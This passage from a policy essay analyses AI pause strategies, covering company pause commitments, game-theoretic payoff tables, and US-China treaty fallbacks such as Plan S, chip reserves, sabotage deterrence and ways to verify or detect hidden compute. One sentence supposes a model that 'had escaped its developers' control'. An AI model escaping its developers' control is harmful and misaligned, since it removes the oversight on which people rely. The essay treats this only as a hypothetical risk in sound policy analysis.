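Another premise is that stopping now would ruin the fallback, because careless companies would take the lead and nobody would have time to spend on alignment. Nicholas Decker makes the same argument in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker thinks companies can reduce the danger through expensive precautions, such as closer monitoring and delays, but only while they are ahead. If the leaders paused, others would catch up and the companies would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting looks safer to him than to those who disagree with him.

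Mowshowitz agrees that an extreme version of stopping could damage Plan C. He is unsure about moderate versions but expects them to help even Plan C on balance, and he thinks the two efforts can support each other. Whether they do is hard to settle by argument. The Partial Test Ban suggests that a smaller agreement can ease the pressure for a larger one. So Plan C might also damage Plan A, because people who believe that the careful companies will pause at the right moment have less reason to demand that everyone pause today.

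### How much lead is there to spend?

Plan C also requires the careful companies to have a lead long enough for a useful pause. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay by CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. Amodei estimates longer leads, but he still puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his estimates, a pause could last up to a year if every leading American company joined, but at most a few months if one stayed out.

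Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on how hard alignment is. In September Amodei wrote that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years. On either view, a few months would fall short. A lead that short might still help if companies had planned in detail how to use it. But a fallback that needs nearly all the leading companies to agree is only a little easier to arrange than a pause by all of them.

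### Who counts as careful?

A company should keep racing only if it would build AI more safely than the rivals that would otherwise win. One reader of StanislavKrym's post used this reasoning to defend Anthropic, arguing that stopping alone is a bad choice if AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when your company builds it quickly and a 60 per cent chance when someone else does.

But a rival may have the same opinion of itself. Two companies can each believe that they offer 80 per cent and the other 60, but at least one of them is wrong. Vitalik makes the broader point that Plan C amounts to racing because you are the good guys. He points out that anyone who feels sure of being right can use the same justification, and if everyone does, they all race.

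At least for a company that cares only about how AI turns out, the objection to stopping alone rests entirely on this belief that the outcome would be better if the company won. If the company thought the chance of a good outcome was 60 per cent whoever won, stopping alone would be no worse than racing. An independent comparison of the companies' safety records could therefore do as much to bring about a slowdown as a guarantee would. It would persuade some companies that their safety advantage is smaller than they thought, though it might also confirm that one of them is safer than the rest.

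### Stop, then resume if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), Geoffrey Irving replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause, and that a company that stops first can have a fallback too. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale research into new capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and works with others to strengthen that definition over time. Its researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

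This removes much of the danger of cooperating alone. Suppose each of two companies puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if the other does. If they race on equal terms, each then sees a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that a joint pause would raise that chance to 90 per cent, and that a company that stops for a while and then resumes has a 40 per cent chance of winning instead of 50.

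| What the first company does | Its estimate if the rival refuses to join | The rival's own estimate if it refuses | How likely the rival must be to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 60 | 80 | 33% |
| Stops, then resumes | 68 | 72 | 9% |

If the company stops alone, the promise to resume reduces its loss from 10 points to 2. The company should therefore stop if it thinks its rival is more than 9 per cent likely to follow, rather than the 33 per cent needed without the promise. Because the company provides this protection for itself, it needs no sponsor.

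The promise also makes refusing less attractive to the rival. A rival that refuses is sure to win if the first company stops for good, but gains only a head start if the first company will resume. This could change the decision of a rival that sees less value in pausing. Suppose it thinks a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome only to 75 per cent. Refusing is worth 80 to it if the first company's stop is permanent and 72 if the stop is temporary, so it would join only a temporary stop. But the rival has to believe the promise. If it sees an even chance that the first company will never resume, refusing is worth 76, which is still more than 75, so it refuses.

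Irving's plan to keep the researchers protects their jobs and also makes a company's promise to resume capabilities work more credible, because a company that had dismissed those staff couldn't easily restart. But a company may also find it awkward to resume after moving many people to alignment, praising the pause in public and winning credit for it.

### Does the deadline invite rivals to wait?

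A rival can also join late. If the first company says it will pause for three months and then see who has followed, a rival can train for most of that time and join just before the end. It then gets both the joint pause and a lead. If every company reasons this way, none will pause first. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar problem in their model of firms that watch each other closely.

A company that pauses training could avoid rewarding rivals who continue by promising to match them. Before pausing again, it would do as much training as they did during its pause, so they would gain nothing by delaying their own. The escalator clause in the naval treaties worked similarly, letting members add ships in proportion to one another's additions. The company would need to know how much training its rivals had done, which is difficult to learn without evaluators in their offices.

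A short pause does the company little harm but gives others hardly any time to respond. A rival's board may need a month to decide, and a legislature much longer. A year-long pause would give them time, but a company with a lead of a few months could lose it and fall well behind.

Anthropic's delay did not test Irving's plan, because in the passage announcing it, Amodei set a restart date that did not depend on what other companies did. A rival reading it had no reason to think that joining would extend the pause, and could wait until January. The delay would have been a better test if Anthropic had offered to continue it for as long as named rivals also paused and let evaluators check.

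### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

Irving argues that asking a company to pause only if others do is no easier than asking it to pause alone, even though the company gives up less. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals will behave, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. Pausing alone requires no such judgement, because a company knows whether it has stopped its own training.

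The events of that autumn show how ambiguous the evidence of a slowdown can be. OpenAI shelved one model because of its safety tests, then released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic might have counted this as the start of a mutual slowdown, since OpenAI had given up a release, or as normal development, since only the release was late. OpenAI could also have read Anthropic's actions either way, since Anthropic delayed one stage of training while its other research continued.

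A company that pauses first still has to judge whether others have followed closely enough for it to stay paused. But while the evidence is unclear, it stays paused until it is convinced that others haven't followed, whereas a company that promised to pause if others do keeps racing until it is convinced that they have. This difference may decide the outcome of a race in which nobody can see clearly what the others are doing.

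Companies may still not agree to stop first, because the rule that favours pausing also does more harm to a company that misjudges its rivals, and the people who run a company may fear that mistake most. Irving's argument shows that conditional promises are harder to keep than they look. It is weaker evidence that unconditional promises are easier to obtain, since Anthropic gave up the best-known one in February.

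### Do easy promises replace hard ones?

Anthropic's critics say the company gave up a commitment that might have forced it to stop, and then adopted several that let it continue. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision.

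Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success pressures others to copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can spread commitments without an agreement, and it works best for practices that require little sacrifice and help attract staff. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, which gives rivals a reason to keep going.

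Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company leading the race to the top also leads the race to superintelligence, and so speeds up everyone else. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei admits the tension, and also admits that a company in second place can raise other companies' standards, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

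The charge is fair in that evaluators, audits and a fixed six-week delay are all easier commitments than an open-ended pause. It is less clear that they replaced a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped its old promise seven months before it offered evaluators and nine months before it announced the delay, so the new measures can't have been the immediate reason for dropping it. It has also asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs, which a company looking only for easy promises would have little reason to do.

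A promise that is easy to keep can make a harder one possible later. A promise to admit embedded evaluators is the best candidate, because a conditional pause would need them. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind admit evaluators with similar access, each company could verify a slowdown by the others, and Anthropic would find it much harder to explain why its June condition had not been met. The six-week delay would not help a later agreement in this way.

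## What fallback could support an agreement between the United States and China?

A law that slowed every American developer would still leave them exposed to competition from Chinese developers, so a long slowdown probably needs an agreement between the two governments. The most useful fallback would let a country that kept its word recover quickly after the other breached the agreement, without making it easier for either country to break out first. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on little more than talking and warning each other about accidents, so they were far from needing such a fallback.

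### Where the talks stand

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. He left limits on chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical.

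In mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Even a detailed agreement on military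 use would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

### What the incident channel changes

The channel is a low-regret step because it takes only a few officials' time in each country, and neither country loses much if the other never calls. But it does little for a country that slows down alone, because an alert won't help that country catch up.

A channel that keeps incidents from turning into a war could make a slowdown slightly less attractive, because it is worth most when both countries race and incidents are more likely. Suppose it adds 0.1 to each country's payoff when both race and 0.05 when only one does. With the hunters' payoffs, the cooperation threshold rises from 67 to 68 per cent. If regular contact makes each country even two percentage points more confident that the other will slow down, that more than offsets the rise.

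An alert could matter more by changing what a government believes about the danger. In the earlier example, a party was in a stag hunt only if it put the chance of disaster above 10 per cent. News that a rival's model had escaped its developers' control might raise a sceptical government's estimate above that threshold.

However, a country has reasons not to send an alert, since its rival would learn that something has gone wrong and perhaps how capable the model is. Governments have also ignored existing channels. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

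### If the other side refuses, cheats or leaves

Four proposals go further than the channel, and each has a different answer to a rival that doesn't cooperate.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause first and resume slowly only if talks fail, which applies Irving's temporary stop to countries. This limits what the United States would lose by going first. Lifland adds that the pause would help show China that the United States is serious, and that the United States should also try to slow China down if the talks fail.

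The plan doesn't leave much time to negotiate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The nuclear test ban talks took almost five years to produce even a partial treaty. Negotiators would therefore probably have to use a pause to seek a simple interim deal, such as a joint halt to the largest training runs while talks continued.

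The paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, includes a full draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, and would monitor those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since several models from 2025 already exceeded it. The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council. Countries that stayed out would face a chip embargo and perhaps sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack a project trying to build superintelligence.

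In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely mainly on sabotage, a safeguard that works without a treaty or any trust. They expect that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation.

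Amodei would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit which advanced chips China can buy. He rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

| Proposal | If the other side won't agree | If it agrees, then cheats or leaves | Main effect on the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Resume slowly and try to slow the rival | Whatever the treaty provides | Raises S for the country that pauses first |
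| Plan S | Embargo, sanctions, sabotage as a last resort | Inspections, then the same; a country that leaves gives up its chips | Raises S and lowers the other side's T |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Sabotage any bid for dominance | The same | Lowers the other side's T |
| Amodei's plan | Keep export controls and a lead | The same | Raises S, but also P |

In theory, sabotage is a powerful deterrent. If the threat of it halves a deserter's expected payoff, T falls from 3 to 1.5 and the cooperation threshold drops from 67 to 44 per cent. But faulty intelligence might lead a country to attack a rival that was complying. If fear of such mistakes lowers each cooperating country's payoff by one unit, R falls to 3 and the threshold rises to 57 per cent, which cancels more than half of the benefit.

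The threat also might not work between great powers. The attacks that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, such as the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites, hit a country without nuclear weapons. China has them, so an American president would have to think much harder before bombing a data centre there. Plan S calls for members not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a government whose data centre had been attacked might not feel bound by that.

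### Who decides that someone has cheated?

Under Plan S, a country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, about as many as the United States first asked of the Soviet Union in the test ban talks.

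However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the treaty's inspectors learn, so that each can judge for itself whether the other has cheated. But a country that decided the other had cheated would have few responses stronger than sanctions and milder than sabotage. The naval treaties' escalator clause suggests one, which is to let the injured country exceed the limits by as much as the cheater did.

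A country can leave Plan S if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as under the 1963 test ban. But it must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the test ban. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Even then, other countries could attack it for trying to build superintelligence.

This greatly reduces the gain from leaving openly, but it may also mean that no government does so. A government that had lost faith in Plan S would do better to cheat in secret than to give notice and surrender its chips, like the governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model when the penalty for using an escape clause is too high. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

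A negotiator could add stronger barriers, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Using these barriers would not require a council vote or bombing. But each country would have to worry that the other might switch off its computers during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

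### Leads, export controls and spare chips

A lead protects a country if the other side breaks the agreement, because the country can lose some ground and still be ahead. But a lead is also valuable if both countries race. If the lead is worth one unit to the United States when it complies alone and half a unit when both countries race, the American threshold falls from 67 to 60 per cent. If those values are swapped, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. American officials who expect their lead to win them the race will therefore see less need for an agreement than officials who see the lead as protection in case China doesn't comply.

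Export controls help preserve that lead, but how they affect China's willingness to cooperate depends on when they end. Suppose they reduce China's payoff by half a unit while they are in place. If they stay in place whatever China does, all four of its payoffs fall equally and its threshold doesn't change. If the United States would lift them once both countries complied, China's payoff from mutual compliance stays the same, the other three fall, and its threshold drops from 67 to 57 per cent.

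So controls could support an agreement if the United States were willing to trade them away, but not if they were permanent. In autumn 2026 it wasn't offering to trade them. It left them out of the September proposal and tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports. Lifting them entirely would be risky, since a country planning to cheat would want the chips. As a compromise, Plan S would let members own large clusters only in facilities that inspectors monitor.

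A reserve of idle chips could serve the same purpose as a lead. The table below compares a reserve that the United States can use only after a confirmed Chinese breach with one that it can use at any time. The numbers are illustrative.

| American reserve | US payoffs (S, T, P) | US threshold | China's payoffs (S, T, P) | China's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3, 2 | 67% | 0, 3, 2 | 67% |
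| Locked until a confirmed breach | 1, 3, 2 | 50% | 0, 2.5, 2 | 57% |
| Usable at any time | 1, 3.5, 2.5 | 75% | −1, 2.5, 1.5 | 63% |

The locked reserve makes both countries more willing to comply because it protects the United States from a Chinese breach and gives China less to gain from one. The unlocked reserve gives the same protection, but it would also help the United States break out first. This raises the American threshold for complying, and because China can work this out too, it has less reason to expect the United States to comply. Russian officials drew a similar conclusion about the warheads the United States kept in storage.

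The difficulty is deciding who can unlock the reserves of idle chips. If both countries have to agree that a breach has occurred, the one that cheated can refuse, but if either can decide alone, it can use its reserve at any time. One solution would be to let either country unlock its own reserve, but only after a delay of several weeks that the other can observe. Inspectors could seal the chips and check continuously that they had no power, which is how Plan S would treat chips whose use nobody can verify.

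The delay matters because countries can quickly put idle chips back into use. Scher and colleagues concede that as long as chips exist at all, a country that decides to break out of the agreement could have a dangerous system a short time later. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

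### Why detection works as a fallback

Quick detection limits what a country can lose by complying alone, as splitting one hunt into ten did for the hunters. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and China starts a secret project. If American intelligence has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the project each month, the project has a 53 per cent chance of staying hidden for all six months. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Several weak methods can also be effective together. With three independent methods, such as satellites, electricity records and informers, each with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the project each month, the chance of missing it for six months would be only 15 per cent.

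Early detection is useful only if the country that was cheated can still respond. A country that finds a secret project after one month has lost a month, which it could recover with a reserve. If it then needs another year to convince its allies or its own leaders, it also loses the rest of its lead. Verification also protects a country from its own mistaken suspicions, since a government that can check a rumour about a secret data centre doesn't have to act on the rumour.

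### What inspectors could check today

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that inspectors could track known and newly made chips much more easily than they could find hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

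Software could then help confirm where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a chip replies to a trusted server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to the server within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of it. The same paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later treaty might need.

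Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. If a question arises later, the owner has to show that the work it declared would have produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors could then catch undeclared work without reading the owner's data as it passes. The method would not help with data centres that inspectors don't know about.

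Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips as powerful as the H100 would fit in a shipping container. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. They could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively hid them.

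How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The table below shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach the limit in Plan S and the much higher limit of 10²⁷ operations in two other proposals. The times assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
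| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

A cluster too small for satellites to find could exceed Plan S's limit within a month, but would be useless for a training run a thousand times larger. The higher limit is therefore far easier to verify, though it might permit dangerous systems. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need five years to reach Plan S's limit. Plan S requires inspectors to monitor anything larger, but they can only monitor clusters that someone finds.

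Better training methods also make hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁷ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and monitor it by interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cautions that monitoring known chips cannot rule out research in secret data centres.

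### The case against relying on an agreement

Even with strong political support, an agreement might not last long. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that distrustful countries would race ahead where inspectors couldn't see, and that advances in research would let them do more with hidden chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also fears that a treaty could concentrate power in a few hands or give ground to authoritarian governments. If an international body had to approve each new model as safe, countries might have to share the secrets that keep them ahead. Carlsmith still thinks the world should build the ability to slow down, in case evidence of danger grows.

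Enforcement is a separate weakness, because a country that detects cheating still has to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a violation, and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Plan S answers the first question but depends on threats that a nuclear-armed rival might not believe.

Trust was also low in 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides were discussing an alert system amid accusations of AI theft. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI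 cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

These objections are strongest against a treaty meant to last for decades. A shorter agreement would only need to keep hidden projects small for a year or two, and existing methods are much closer to achieving that. But if Lifland is right about how long it will take to make AI safe, a short agreement would have to lead to a longer one.

### How China presents its position

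China's leaders have publicly asked for more cooperation than Trump has. Xi called for AI to remain under human control when he visited the White House in September (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), and urged the two countries to coordinate on safety in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence of what China would accept. A country that is behind can gain from rules that hold back the country ahead, and Xi gave up nothing by asking for them.

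China also connects AI to trade. Its commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in 2023, opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is plainly aimed at policies like American chip controls. Chinese officials are therefore unlikely to see those controls as a neutral precaution against cheating.

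Chinese officials may also be suspicious of inspection. Chow reports that former American officials have argued for the talks on the grounds that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to limit what it shares, as Khrushchev did.

China would probably accept only a fallback that applied equally to both countries, such as a locked reserve of the same size for each. Plan S already gives them equal power on its council. But equal reserves would not preserve the American lead, which Amodei and many officials in Washington see as their main protection if China cheats.
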